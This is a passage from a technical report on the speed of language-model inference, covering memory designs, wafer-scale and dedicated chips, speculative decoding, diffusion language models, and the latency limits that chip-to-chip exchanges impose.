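| Cerebras | Llama 3.3 70B | 70 | 70 | 2,500 | 0.40 |
| Cerebras | Kimi K2.6 | 1,000 | 32 | 981 | 1.02 |
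| Cerebras | Llama 3.1 405B | 405 | 405 | 969 | 1.03 |
| Cerebras | GPT-5.6 Sol | not published | not published | up to 750 | 1.33 |

Only the Groq figure is known to be for a long context. Some of these systems may draft tokens in advance, in which case a forward pass takes longer than the time in the last column.

### LIMINAL's comparison of memories

Davies and colleagues applied their LIMINAL model to five kinds of chip, each with its own type of memory. One has today's HBM3, and another has its successor HBM4. In the third, DRAM sits in layers directly on top of the processor, which allows many more connections than HBM. The last two have only SRAM, one as a single chip and the other as a small wafer-scale design of 25 sections. The last column of this table follows from the capacities, with 8-bit weights and no room for caches:

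| Memory | Bandwidth per chip (terabytes per second) | Capacity per chip (gigabytes) | Chips needed to hold Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM3 | 4 | 96 | 5 |
| HBM4 | 18 | 192 | 3 |
| Stacked 3D DRAM | 30 | 36 | 12 |
| SRAM only | 117 | 0.5 | 791 |
| Wafer-scale SRAM | 2,250 | 11 | 37 |

At a context of 128,000 tokens, the study predicts 1,500 to 2,800 tokens per second for stacked DRAM and both SRAM designs. With 128 chips working on each layer of Llama 405B, a short context and exchanges that take 1.5 microseconds each, LIMINAL's equation gives about 1,350 tokens per second for HBM4, 1,500 for stacked DRAM and 1,700 for SRAM. Going from stacked DRAM to SRAM nearly quadruples the bandwidth but raises the speed by only 13 percent, because the exchanges take up most of the time. The wafer-scale design gains more from its faster exchanges, which take as little as 0.8 microseconds, than from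 its faster memory.

SRAM needs 791 chips for this small gain, compared with 128 for stacked DRAM. If each processor draws 800 watts, as the study assumes, the SRAM chips would draw over 600 kilowatts, and the processors in the stacked-DRAM chips would draw about 100 kilowatts.

Efficiency also depends on the speed a provider wants to sell. For Llama 3 70B with a short context, Davies and colleagues find that the wafer-scale design delivers at least ten times as many tokens per watt as HBM3 at very high speeds. At low speeds, both SRAM designs are nearly ten times less cost-effective than the others. HBM chips are efficient when they serve many users at once, and an SRAM chip has no room for that many users' caches.

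The Cerebras wafer has little to gain from a larger batch. It can do 15.6 quadrillion FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers, or 0.74 FLOP for each byte it can read, compared with 281 on the B200. Serving one user with 16-bit weights already takes 1 FLOP per byte, more than the wafer can do, so a second user's arithmetic takes as long as the first's.

LIMINAL's range looks reasonable for mid-sized models and too high for the largest when compared with the measured speeds. Llama 3.3 70B ran at 2,500 tokens per second, which is within the range. Llama 405B ran at 969, about two thirds of the lower end, and probably with a much shorter context than the study assumes. Gemma ran at 3,431, which is above the range, but it has less than half as many weights as the smallest model in the study. The HC1 is consistent with the study's conclusion that exceeding 10,000 tokens per second will require smaller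 models, shorter contexts or better algorithms.

The study contradicts itself on long contexts. It says in one passage that SRAM-only and wafer-scale chips lack the capacity to serve even small models at 128,000 tokens, but the same section's summary includes them in the 1,500 to 2,800 range at that length. Groq's result resolves the question for one small model, Gemma, because 256 chips together had enough memory for the model and 100,000 tokens of context. Memory capacity limits how large the model can be and how many users with long contexts the chips can hold.

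### What the speed costs

The 42.9-gigabyte cache of a single Llama 3 70B user with 128,000 tokens would fill almost exactly one wafer. DeepSeek V4 Pro is a larger model, with 1.6 trillion weights. Xie and colleagues calculated that with a context of a million tokens, it needs around 20 wafers to run at all and around 40 to serve 256 requests at once. The 40-wafer system costs more than $20 million and draws a megawatt or more.

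A pipeline makes the shortage worse because keeping 20 wafers busy requires at least 20 simultaneous requests, each at a different stage and with its own cache. Owen (2026), in *How Cerebras runs a 3T-parameter model on 44 GB chips*, therefore recommends judging Cerebras's speeds together with the number of simultaneous requests and the tokens per second per megawatt.

Cerebras has dealt with the shortage partly by limiting context. In May 2026 its public service accepted at most 128,000 tokens. Xie and colleagues examined about 432,000 requests from programming agents and found that the median length was 96,300 tokens and nearly half exceeded Cerebras's limit. They expect OpenAI to offer Sol on Cerebras with 256,000 tokens of context instead of the full million.

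Wafer-scale systems provide little memory for their price. Xie and colleagues estimate that 24 CS-3 systems cost as much as five racks of NVIDIA's GB300, which together hold 100 terabytes of HBM, nearly 100 times the wafers' SRAM capacity. A finished wafer costs Cerebras around $20,000, but the parts for a whole system cost about $450,000, mostly because the wafer needs custom equipment to supply 25 kilowatts and remove the heat. The CS-4 generates tokens faster than the CS-3, but it draws 125 to 135 kilowatts per rack, so it uses almost as much energy per token.

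Providers can save wafers by leaving the prompt to GPUs. Reading the prompt, called prefill, needs arithmetic more than bandwidth, and a wafer can do only about as much arithmetic as seven B200s. *Cerebras launches disaggregated inference* (Talpade, 2026) reports that a system in which AMD GPUs read the prompts and wafers write the answers produces five times as many tokens per megawatt at the same speed. On December 1, NVIDIA and Cerebras announced a joint design that splits the work in the same way. GeekRadar's *NVIDIA and Cerebras split an AI answer between two machines* (2026) notes that this design makes every request depend on the network. The GPUs have to send the KV cache to the wafers before writing can begin. For a 128,000-token prompt to Llama 3 70B on four CS-3 wafers, each wafer would receive 10.7 gigabytes, which would take about 70 milliseconds.

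NVIDIA can also split the work differently and keep the cache off the SRAM chips, with its GPUs holding the cache and computing attention while the Groq chips compute the feed-forward blocks. This makes room for long contexts and many users, but each token has to travel back and forth between the machines in every layer with full attention. With 80 such layers and 2 microseconds each way, the trips would take 320 microseconds per token and limit the speed to about 3,100 tokens per second.

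Combining two kinds of hardware also requires the buyer to predict future workloads. Xie and colleagues point out that the buyer fixes the ratio of prefill to decoding capacity when ordering, though the systems should last five years or more. The ratio that workloads need has shifted repeatedly in recent years. Reasoning models made outputs longer, and then agents began to reuse stored prompts, which reduced prefill work. A provider with only GPUs can reassign them between prefill and decoding.

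## Producing several tokens in one pass

If an H100 running Llama 3 70B for a single user processed five tokens in one forward pass, reading the 16-bit weights would still take 42 milliseconds, and the arithmetic would rise only from 0.14 to 0.7 milliseconds. The five tokens would also share one read of the KV cache, because they belong to the same text. In a group of chips, each all-reduce would carry five short lists instead of one, but its fixed delay would stay the same. The pass would take barely longer, so the model could write almost five times as fast.

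The second to fifth tokens do not exist yet when the pass begins, so something has to guess them. In speculative decoding, a faster method drafts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all at once. A diffusion language model fills a whole block of text with guesses and improves them together over several passes.

### Drafting and checking

Computer processors have long started tasks before it is certain that the program needs them. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022) applied this idea to language models in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*.

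First, a small model writes a draft of g tokens, one after another, and the software records the probability q that the small model gave each one. The large model then processes the whole draft in one forward pass, as it would process a prompt. This yields the large model's probability p for each draft token and its probabilities for the token that follows the draft.

The software then goes through the draft from the start and accepts each token with probability min(1, p/q). At the first rejection, it discards that token and everything after it. It draws a replacement with probabilities proportional to max(0, p − q), so the replacement is always a token to which the small model gave a lower probability than the large model did. If it accepts every draft token, the software draws one more from the large model's probabilities for the next position. Each pass of the large model therefore produces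 at least one token and at most g + 1.

Suppose only three tokens are possible at some position:

| Token | Small model (q) | Large model (p) | Output from accepted drafts | Output from replacements | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "now" | 60% | 40% | 40% | 0% | 40% |
| "not" | 30% | 50% | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| "soon" | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0% | 10% |

The small model proposes "now" more often than the large model would, so the software accepts it only two times in three. The rejections make up 20 percent of all cases, and the software replaces "now" with "not" in each of them. The resulting word frequencies match the large model's probabilities exactly.

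A bad draft model makes the system slower but does not change the probabilities of its output. Suppose the draft model gives a token probability q and the large model gives it p. The token enters the output as an accepted draft with probability q × min(1, p/q), which equals min(p, q). Adding this up over all tokens gives the acceptance rate a, so a rejection happens with probability 1 − a. After a rejection, the replacement is drawn in proportion to max(0, p − q). These values also add up to 1 − a, so dividing them by 1 − a turns them into probabilities. Multiplying by the chance of a rejection cancels that division, so the token enters as a replacement with probability max(0, p − q), which equals p − min(p, q). Adding the probabilities of the two routes gives p.

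In practice, speculative decoding can change a model's output slightly. *Speculative Decoding* (2026), a test of several variants on Llama 3.1 8B, found that the length of the answers changed somewhat even when the software always picked the most probable token. The length also changed with the batch size when there was no draft model, so the likely cause is rounding. Chips add numbers in a different order when they process a different number of tokens, which can change the rounded result.

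### Returns from a longer draft

If every draft token has the same chance a of passing, the first k tokens all pass with probability a^k. The large model always contributes one token of its own, so the expected number of tokens per pass is

1 + a + a² + … + a^g = (1 − a^(g+1)) / (1 − a).

With an acceptance rate of 0.8 and a draft of four tokens, this comes to 3.36. Erdil uses g in place of g + 1, which leaves out the extra token after a fully accepted draft and gives 2.95.

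Drafting takes time too. If one pass of the small model takes a fraction c of the time of a large one, the speed-up is the number of tokens per pass divided by 1 + g × c. The large model also does arithmetic for draft tokens that the software then throws away. For an acceptance rate of 0.8 and c = 0.05, the formulas of Leviathan and colleagues give these values:

| Draft length | Tokens per pass | Speed-up | Large model's arithmetic per token, compared with ordinary decoding |
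|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.80 | 1.71 | 1.1 times |
| 2 | 2.44 | 2.22 | 1.2 times |
| 4 | 3.36 | 2.80 | 1.5 times |
| 8 | 4.33 | 3.09 | 2.1 times |
| 16 | 4.89 | 2.72 | 3.5 times |

Even an endless draft that took no time to produce would yield only 1/(1 − a) tokens per pass, which is 5 here. The limit is 2.5 at an acceptance rate of 0.6 and 10 at 0.9. Drafting more accurately therefore helps more than drafting more tokens, provided it is still fast.

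Leviathan and colleagues saw this trade-off when they sped up T5-XXL, a Google model with 11 billion weights, on a single TPU v4 chip handling one request at a time. A draft model with 77 million weights made English-to-German translation 2.6 times as fast and news summarization 2.3 times as fast. A draft model with 800 million weights had a higher acceptance rate in translation (0.71 instead of 0.62) but made translation only 1.4 times as fast, because each of its passes took about 11 percent as long as one of the large model's. A simple table of which token tends to follow which had an acceptance rate of 0.2 and still made translation 1.25 times as fast.

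Erdil sampled Llama models of different sizes and found acceptance rates between 0.7 and 0.9. Assuming 0.8, with Llama 3 8B as the draft model and 16-bit weights on H100s, the detailed cost model gives these efficient set-ups:

| Model | Tokens per second without drafts | Tokens per second with drafts | Batch size | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 69 | 95 | 127 → 73 | $0.52 → $0.51 |
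| Llama 3.1 405B | 35 | 71 | 80 → 26 | $6.54 → $7.33 |

The larger model runs twice as fast at a slightly higher cost. The smaller one runs 38 percent faster (Erdil gives 66 percent, which does not fit these speeds). Some of the gain comes from the smaller batches.

The 405-billion-weight model gains more than the 70-billion-weight one because the draft model, Llama 3 8B, is faster relative to it. By the square-root rule, a pass of the draft model takes about a third as long as a pass of the 70-billion-weight model and about a seventh as long as a pass of the 405-billion-weight one. With those values of c, the formula allows speed-ups of at most 1.5 and 2.2, close to Erdil's results. A good draft model needs few layers, because every token must go through all of them, with exchanges between chips in each. Llama 3 8B has only a ninth of the weights of Llama 3 70B, but it still has 32 layers.

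### Drafts from the model's own results

Newer methods therefore attach the drafter to the large model. In multi-token prediction, which DeepSeek used for DeepSeek-V3, developers train small extra modules, called heads, to predict tokens further ahead from the numbers the large model has just computed. These numbers already contain much of the information the large model has extracted from the text, so one or two extra layers can predict accurately. EAGLE, a widely used family of drafters, also builds on the large model's internal results, but developers can add it to an already trained model. Many systems draft a tree with several candidates for each position, so that the large model can accept whichever branch passes its check.

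Engineers rate a drafter by its acceptance length, the average number of tokens per checking pass, including the one that the large model supplies (*SPEED-Bench*, 2026). The best drafters of 2026 reach between four and five, and recent improvements have been small. *REAL Loss* (2026) compared its new method of training a drafter with others. When the software sampled tokens at random, acceptance lengths over nine kinds of task ran from 4.66 to 4.79, so the new method was at most 3 percent better than its rivals. *Give the Drafter a Second Chance to Guess* (2026) lets the drafter revise its guesses before the check, which raised the acceptance length by 5 to 10 percent and the speed by 4 to 9 percent compared with EAGLE-3.1.

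The speed-up is usually well below the acceptance length because drafting and checking both take time. On Llama 3.1 8B with one user, *Margins, Not Windows* (2026) measured speed-ups of 1.4 to 1.9 times for EAGLE-3. The paper's own lossy method reached 2.2 to 2.8 times, but it accepts some tokens the exact rule would reject, so it doesn't guarantee unchanged output.

Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) includes a measurement of multi-token prediction. Gemma 4 26B, a mixture-of-experts model with 25.2 billion weights, of which 3.8 billion are active, wrote 204 tokens per second on an H100 without drafts and 303 with them. That is a gain of 49 percent. (The report lists 1.4 tokens per pass for this set-up, which is too few for such a gain, so the two measurements probably differ in some detail.)

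Mixture-of-experts models gain less from drafts when they serve one user, because each draft token may use different experts. Gemma 4 uses 8 of 128 experts per layer for each token. If the choices were random, the chip would have to read about 35 experts per layer to check five tokens, more than four times as many as for one token. Neighbouring tokens share more experts than that in practice, but checking them still adds appreciable time.

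### Large batches use up the spare arithmetic

Drafting and batching use the same idle arithmetic units. With four draft tokens per request, each request adds five tokens to a pass, so about 59 requests reach the H100's critical batch size of 296. In *Give the Drafter a Second Chance to Guess*, the large model checks 48 candidates per request, so about six requests would be enough.

In *Margins, Not Windows*, the speed-up from EAGLE-3 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 1.93 with one request to 1.72 with four and 1.14 with sixteen. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, it fell from 1.81 to 1.04. Ma (2026), in *Only Accepted Tokens Count*, measured the energy that drafts save on H100 and H200 chips with up to 64 requests at a time. The saving shrank as the batch grew, and it became a loss at large batch sizes for drafters that propose a whole block at once.

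Mixture-of-experts models reach the arithmetic limit only at very large batch sizes, so *SPEED-Bench* predicts that drafts will help them even on busy servers. Drafts also keep some of their benefit with long contexts, which leave arithmetic units idle. At 128,000 tokens of context, Llama 3 70B does only about 11 FLOP for each byte of cache it reads. An H100 could check more than twenty tokens per user in the time it takes to read that user's cache, however many users share the chip.

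The Cerebras wafer has no idle arithmetic capacity even with one user, so checking five tokens takes about five times as much arithmetic time as producing one. Drafting tokens can still save time, because a single pass incurs the fixed delays once.

### Diffusion language models

According to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*, the best speculative decoding produces three to six tokens per pass with a typical draft of eight tokens. DiffusionGemma, a version of Gemma 4 26B that Google DeepMind retrained to write in blocks of 256 tokens, averages about 20 tokens per pass.

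Each block starts as 256 random tokens. In every pass, the model processes the whole block and the text before it, and computes probabilities for all 256 positions. The software keeps the tokens whose predictions are most certain and replaces the rest with new random ones. The next pass also receives the previous predictions and can still change any token in the block. The process stops when the predictions are almost certain at every position and the most probable text has stayed the same for two passes in a row, or after 48 passes. A block takes about 12 passes on average. One more pass then stores the finished block's keys and values, and the model starts on the next block. Some other diffusion models start with blanks instead of random tokens and fill in a few in each pass.

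The speed is the number of tokens per pass divided by the time per pass. On an H100 with one user and 8-bit weights, a pass takes 13.56 milliseconds and yields 19.74 tokens on average, which gives 1,456 tokens per second. That is seven times the speed of the original Gemma 4 and nearly five times its speed with multi-token prediction.

A pass over a block of 256 tokens keeps the GPU busy only 3.2 times as long as a pass over one token. The block needs 84 different experts per layer instead of 8, which makes the expert computations take 4.3 times as long. If experts were chosen at random, the block would need nearly all 128, so tokens in a block tend to share experts. The DiffusionGemma team estimates that the feed-forward part of a conventional model would slow down by less than a factor of two.

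DiffusionGemma processes 256 tokens in each pass to finalize about 20, so each finished token takes about 13 times as much arithmetic as in ordinary decoding. A busy server doesn't have that much spare computing capacity, so at around 32 simultaneous users the original Gemma 4 overtakes DiffusionGemma in total throughput, though the team had not yet tuned its software for large batches.

Diffusion is fast only if the model needs few passes. *UNIFUSION* (2026) turned the small model GPT-2 into a diffusion model and had it write 512 tokens. It was 17 times as fast as the original with 16 passes, but only 1.06 times as fast with 256. DiffusionGemma settled about 5 tokens per pass after its first stage of retraining. A second stage, which rewarded good answers and taught the model to reach them in fewer passes, raised this to nearly 20. NVIDIA's Nemotron Diffusion models have two to eight times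 the throughput of similar ordinary models, according to *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026). Yet when the DiffusionGemma team ran the 14-billion-weight Nemotron model for one user on an H100, it settled 1.8 tokens per pass and wrote 49 tokens per second. The chip's bandwidth would allow an ordinary model of that size, at the same 16-bit precision, to write about 120 tokens per second.

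The company Inception has sold diffusion models since 2025. Khanna, Kharbanda and colleagues introduced its first two, which write code, in *Mercury*. *Text Generation by Diffusion* gives their speeds on an H100 as 737 and 1,109 tokens per second, compared with 207 for Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B, an ordinary model. The slower one beat Qwen and several other small models on at least four of six coding tests, but both Mercury models lost to DeepSeek Coder V2 Lite on all six. Google DeepMind's Gemini Diffusion also dates from 2025, and the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* notes that both companies offer these models only through their own services.

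Since then Inception's models have become much better at about the same speed. Inception's *Introducing Mercury 2* reports 1,009 tokens per second on Blackwell GPUs for the February 2026 version, although the DiffusionGemma team measured only 550 to 600 through the public service. The Decoder's *Inception launches Mercury 2, the first diffusion-based language reasoning model* lists response times of 1.7 seconds for Mercury 2, 14.4 for Gemini 3 Flash and 23.4 for Claude Haiku 4.5 with reasoning turned on. Inception's *Introducing Mercury 2.5* reports 1,107 tokens per second for the next version. Inception's *Diffusion at Scale* reports 1,068 for Mercury 3, which was released in October 2026 and is more than 40 times as large as the first Mercury. Mercury 3 outperforms GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, the small, fast models of OpenAI and Anthropic, at four to eight times their speed. By the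 square-root rule, making a conventional model 40 times as large would make it about six times slower, so newer chips, more chips per model or a mixture-of-experts design must have offset the effect of Mercury 3's size. No diffusion model yet competes with the largest models of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

### Tokens that depend on one another

When a model picks several tokens in one pass, it picks each without conditioning on the others. *ParallelBench* (2025) illustrates the problem with a sentence that could name either New York or Mexico City. If both are equally likely, the first word is "New" or "Mexico" and the second is "York" or "City", each with a probability of one half. A model that draws the two words independently writes "New City" a quarter of the time and "Mexico York" another quarter. A model that generates one token at a time can draw "New" first and then give "York" nearly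 all the probability.

When the model settles several tokens at once, it multiplies the separate probabilities for each position instead of using the probability of the whole combination, as *Dependency-Guided Parallel Decoding in Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2026) explains. The two agree only if the tokens are independent given the text so far. *ParallelBench* found that diffusion models lose a lot of quality on seemingly simple tasks when they settle many tokens at once, and that existing methods are bad at slowing down when needed. These methods also miss chances to go faster. When *DAPD* (2026) gave the diffusion model LLaDA several unrelated questions in one prompt, the standard methods still settled mostly neighbouring tokens and answered one question after another.

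DiffusionGemma limits the damage with a budget for uncertainty. In each pass, it accepts tokens from lowest to highest entropy until their entropies add up to more than 0.1. Entropy measures uncertainty and is zero when one token has all the probability. A nearly certain token cannot depend much on the others, so the model can safely settle many of these together. A fifty-fifty choice has an entropy of 0.69 (with natural logarithms), which exceeds the whole budget, so the model can settle at most one such choice per pass.

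The cost in quality is clearest when the same weights write in both ways, because DiffusionGemma can still produce one token at a time. These are its scores with reasoning turned on, next to those of the original Gemma 4:

| Test | Gemma 4 | DiffusionGemma, one token at a time | DiffusionGemma, in blocks | Tokens per pass in blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 96.7 | 96.6 | 96.3 | 23.2 |
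| HumanEval (short programs) | 98.8 | 98.2 | 94.5 | 23.0 |
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 88.3 | 84.2 | 69.1 | 19.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (harder programs) | 77.1 | 71.4 | 69.1 | 18.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 82.3 | 79.8 | 73.2 | 16.7 |
| Codeforces (programming contests, rating) | 1,718 | 1,569 | 1,429 | 15.1 |

Writing in blocks barely lowers DiffusionGemma's scores on school mathematics. On competition mathematics, the model scores 19 points below Gemma 4, and writing in blocks accounts for 15 of those points. Some of that loss may come from shorter reasoning, since the model averages about 4,000 tokens per answer when writing in blocks and 5,200 when writing one token at a time. The loss is avoidable, since Mercury 2 scored 91.7 on the same problems, more than Gemma 4, though Inception does not publish Mercury 2's size.

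Training for a particular task can also teach a model to settle tokens that depend on one another. DiffusionGemma at first solved no Sudoku puzzles, even with about 41 passes per block. After extra training on Sudoku, it solved 84 percent with fewer than 11 passes.

### Which tokens gain least

The acceptance rate measures how far the probabilities of the two models overlap, which is slightly different from how predictable the text is. If ten words would fit equally well and both models give each of them a probability of 10 percent, the token is hard to predict, but the software accepts every draft. The software rejects drafts where the large model's probabilities reflect information that the drafter's do not.

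*Acceptance Dynamics Across Cognitive Domains in Speculative Decoding* (2026) compared four kinds of text using nearly 100,000 draft tokens. Chat had both the highest entropy and the highest acceptance rate, and it was the only kind with an expected accepted length above one token, at 1.065. Unpredictable text therefore does not always gain the least from speculative decoding.

In mathematics and programming, harder tasks seem to yield fewer tokens per pass. Of the three tests in *Margins, Not Windows*, accepted drafts were shortest on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. With one user, EAGLE-3 made Llama 3.1 8B 1.38 times as fast on MATH-500, compared with 1.93 times on school mathematics. This ranking did not hold in larger batches, and with sixteen requests MATH-500 had the highest speed-up of the three. DiffusionGemma settles a third fewer tokens per pass on programming contests than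 on short programs. But it settles 20.8 per pass on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning puzzles, and only 9 when it follows writing instructions without reasoning first. Rigid formats are the easiest, and the model needs just two or three passes to extract data into a fixed structure.

The differences between kinds of text are thus mostly less than a factor of two. But these averages mix hard and easy tokens, and even a difficult proof consists largely of standard phrases and copied formulas. Suppose a drafter always guesses the first nineteen of every twenty tokens correctly and never guesses the twentieth. The large model then produces 20 tokens per pass, but each token the drafter cannot guess still takes a full forward pass. A 60,000-token chain of reasoning would therefore need 3,000 passes, one after another.

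## The shortest time a forward pass could take

Suppose chips could read weights instantly and do the arithmetic in no time at all. The chips that share a layer would still have to exchange results before going on to the next step, so a forward pass would take at least

layers × exchanges per layer × delay per exchange.

With 100 layers and the three exchanges per layer that Davies and colleagues assume, each token needs 300 exchanges, one after another. The maximum speed then depends only on the delay:

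| Delay per exchange | Time per token (microseconds) | Maximum tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 microseconds | 450 | 2,200 |
| 800 nanoseconds | 240 | 4,200 |
| 200 nanoseconds | 60 | 16,700 |
| 50 nanoseconds | 15 | 67,000 |

Davies and colleagues use 1.5 microseconds for large groups of chips and 200 nanoseconds for small ones. They base these figures on CXL, a standard for fast links between processors and memory, and on similar chips with few ports. Their figure for a hypothetical wafer-scale chip is 800 nanoseconds. Anton, a supercomputer that simulates the motion of molecules, has reached 50 nanoseconds, but only for a single hop between chips.

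If chips swap their sums in pairs, each sum covers twice as many chips after every step, so a full exchange among 128 chips takes seven steps. At 50 nanoseconds per step, the exchange takes 350 nanoseconds, and the 100-layer model can generate at most 9,500 tokens per second. With eight chips, the exchange would take only three steps, and the limit would rise to 22,000 tokens per second.

### Time per layer in real systems

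OpenAI designed its first chip, Jalapeño, to keep fixed delays short. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) compares it with NVIDIA systems on three open models. None of the systems drafted tokens in advance, so the time per token is the time of one forward pass. Dividing it by the number of layers gives the last column, which also includes Taalas's HC1, the chip with a model's weights built into its circuits:

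| System | Model | Layers | Milliseconds per token | Microseconds per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA GB300 | DeepSeek R1 | 61 | 5.90 | 97 |
| NVIDIA GB300 | Kimi K2.5 | 61 | 5.48 | 90 |
| NVIDIA GB200 | GPT-OSS-120B | 36 | 1.87 | 52 |
| Jalapeño | DeepSeek R1 | 61 | 1.43 | 23 |
| Jalapeño | Kimi K2.5 | 61 | 1.44 | 24 |
| Jalapeño | GPT-OSS-120B | 36 | 0.69 | 19 |
| Taalas HC1 | Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 0.06 | 1.8 |

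Kimi K2.5 has about 50% more weights than DeepSeek R1, but both have 61 layers, and they take almost exactly the same time per forward pass on Jalapeño. Eight Jalapeño chips can read DeepSeek R1's active weights in about 0.15 milliseconds, a tenth of the measured time. If exchanges between chips took up all the rest, each would last 7 microseconds, more than four times what Davies and colleagues assume for large groups. Some of that time must go to arithmetic and waiting for memory, so exchanges actually take less.

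According to *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026), the chip saves time because each group of cores reads from its own slice of the HBM over a short path, while a separate network carries the exchanges between groups. On a GPU, every read crosses a more complicated memory system. Shan and colleagues watched the tests in OpenAI's lab, but OpenAI supplied all the numbers. They consider the comparison with Blackwell chips unfair because Jalapeño uses newer memory and will compete with NVIDIA's Rubin.

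GPUs serving one user also fall far short of what their bandwidth allows. Shan, Nishball and Quilici (2026), in *Ultra-High Interactivity on NVIDIA GPUs*, calculate that eight B200s could read the active weights of GLM-5 about 3,000 times per second at 4 bits, or 1,500 times at 8 bits. TileRT reached about 500 tokens per second with 8-bit weights, a third of the 8-bit limit.

### A million times the pace of speech

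People speak at roughly 3.3 tokens per second. For a 100-layer model that writes one token per pass, multiples of that pace leave this much time per layer:

| Multiple of the pace of speech | Tokens per second | Time per layer | Distance light covers in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 330 | 30 microseconds | 9 kilometres |
| 1,000 | 3,300 | 3 microseconds | 900 metres |
| 10,000 | 33,000 | 300 nanoseconds | 90 metres |
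| 100,000 | 330,000 | 30 nanoseconds | 9 metres |
| 1,000,000 | 3.3 million | 3 nanoseconds | 90 centimetres |

At a million times the pace of speech, each of the three exchanges in a layer would have to finish within 1 nanosecond, in which light travels 30 centimetres. All the hardware for one layer would therefore have to fit in a space not much larger than a shoebox. Different layers could be further apart, but every metre between them would add at least 3.3 nanoseconds to the forward pass.

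Current chips are too slow for this even over tiny distances. Erdil (2024), in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, notes that an A100 needs about 30 clock cycles to read from its nearest cache. At 1.41 billion cycles per second, that takes 21 nanoseconds, seven times the time allowed for a whole layer. A read from the larger cache takes 140 to 250 nanoseconds, and the shortest possible matrix multiplication takes about 4.5 microseconds. Light speed would matter only after engineers removed nearly all of these delays.

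### Fewer layers and fewer exchanges

Halving the number of layers in a model halves its minimum time per token. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI under Jared Kaplan compared two models with about 1.5 billion weights each, one with 48 layers and one with 6 much wider layers. The shallow model's loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, was within 3 percent of the deep one's. By the team's formula for how loss falls with size, the shallow model would need about 50 percent more weights to match the deep one. If each layer requires three exchanges of 1.5 microseconds each, going from 48 layers to 6 would raise the limit from 4,600 tokens per second to 37,000.

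Large models have also stayed about as deep while their quality has improved. GPT-3 had 96 layers in 2020, and Kimi K3 has 93. DeepSeek-V3, with 61 layers, matched or beat the 126-layer Llama 405B on most of the tests DeepSeek published. These models also differ in training data and methods, so the comparison shows only that good models need not be very deep.

Loss may understate how much worse a shallow model performs. Each layer adds one step of computation before the model outputs a token, and a model with fewer steps per token may need more tokens to solve the same problem. In the discussion under his 2024 post, Erdil argued that faster models with fewer layers produce worse output, and pointed out that GPT-3.5 was faster than GPT-4. But GPT-4 was also much larger, so this example doesn't isolate the effect of depth.

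Running the attention and feed-forward blocks in parallel, as Google's PaLM models do, can halve the number of exchanges per layer from four to two. At 1.5 microseconds per exchange, this raises the limit for a 100-layer model from 1,700 to 3,300 tokens per second. The PaLM team reported a small loss of quality from this change at 8 billion weights and none at 62 billion.

Developers can also design a model and its software together, as Xiaomi did with the makers of TileRT for its MiMo V2.5 Pro UltraSpeed. Such work is hard to transfer, because a new attention mechanism invalidates much of the schedule engineers worked out for the old one.

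### The argument for dedicated silicon

The essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* that current speeds are a poor guide to how fast LLMs could be. The essay starts from a Cerebras system that ran Llama 70B at 1,500 tokens per second and finished a programming task in 1.5 seconds. Gwern then lists ten ways to go faster and would not be surprised if together they cut that time to about 10 milliseconds.

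About half of the ten ways reduce the number of tokens or passes a task needs. A programming language made for models could express a program in far fewer tokens, and training could compress long reasoning into a few passes. The others shorten each pass. Developers could fuse several layers into one wide layer, build the weights into the chip, or retrain the model as a single network of logic gates with no layers.

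The HC1 has since shown that building the weights into the chip works, at least for a small model. It runs at 17,000 tokens per second, eleven times the speed in Gwern's example, so it produces 170 tokens in 10 milliseconds. To reach Gwern's figure, the task would still have to take about 13 times fewer tokens. The HC1's model also has only a ninth as many weights as Llama 70B. Gwern's suggestion of running chips at 100 gigahertz has much less support. One participant in the discussion of Erdil's post said chips run into physical limits at around 5 gigahertz.

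In the same discussion, under *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, an engineer who works on chips for running models proposed a chip with a separate multiplier for every weight, so that it never has to load weights. The engineer assumed 175 billion weights for GPT-3.5 and calculated that this would take 310,384 times as much silicon as one H100. The hardware could run 1 to 2 million times as fast as the brain, if the brain's circuits work at 1 to 2 kilohertz and the chip runs at the H100's 1.755 gigahertz.

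Erdil replied that so much silicon would be too large for a single clock. With 10¹⁵ multipliers it would cover about 2 square kilometres, and a signal travelling a kilometre per cycle limits the clock to 300 kilohertz, only 300 times the brain's assumed rate. Erdil also noted that the chip can't do all the multiplications in one cycle, because later layers depend on the results of earlier ones.

The engineer answered that the hardware would be about 10,000 chips with optical links, with a group of neighbouring chips handling each layer. Each layer would take ten clock cycles, one for the multiplication and nine for delays. The engineer estimated that a human reaction corresponds to 187 layers. With a 6.25 gigahertz clock, a network of that depth would be a million times as fast as the brain.

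Erdil's objection about area does not hold for the engineer's case, because it is based on 5,700 times as many multipliers as the engineer proposed, and because light has to cross only one layer's chips at a time. The engineer's figure is about half of what it should be, since a multiplier that also adds does two FLOP per cycle. Correcting this gives 620,000 H100s, or about 500 square metres of silicon. Each of GPT-3's 96 layers would take up about 5 square metres, which light crosses in 8 nanoseconds.

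Taalas has since made such circuits far smaller. According to The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026), a single transistor on the HC1 stores a 4-bit weight and multiplies by it. The chip fits 8 billion weights on 815 square millimetres, so 175 billion would need 22 chips, which together would cover about 13 by 13 centimetres. This density depends on using weights of a few bits instead of 16 and never changing them.

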